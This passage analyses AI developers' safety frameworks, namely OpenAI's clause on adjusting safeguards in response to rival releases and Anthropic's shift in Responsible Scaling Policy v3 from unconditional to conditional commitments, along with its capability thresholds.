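Under the framework, when OpenAI's safety advisers make ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already create.

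The framework dates from April 2025 and may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, though the company still used it to classify Astra two weeks later.

The clause drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement lists conditions that rule out simply copying the least careful company, although the statement sounds like permission to do so when read alone.

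But these requirements are weaker than they look. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first one. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also means little if the rival has released its weights, because users can remove the safeguards and almost any restriction is more protective than none. Open-weight models are an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's main estimate, so such a rival could appear fairly soon after OpenAI's release.

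Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, these reports assess both overall and marginal risk. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. This lets Anthropic say publicly that the industry's total risk is too high even while it goes ahead.

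The change divided people who follow AI safety. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the website LessWrong, one commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the old text clearly presented the policy as unconditional. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defends it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

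Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate. This doesn't address the commenter's objection to the loss of a commitment, because outsiders could have held Anthropic to a promise to pause but can't enforce a pause that is left to its discretion.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds avoid the problem of a moving reference point. A model reaches the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for example, if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require hiring one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 can't make a model look less dangerous by that standard, though it can still influence what Anthropic does after a model passes the threshold.

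A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.
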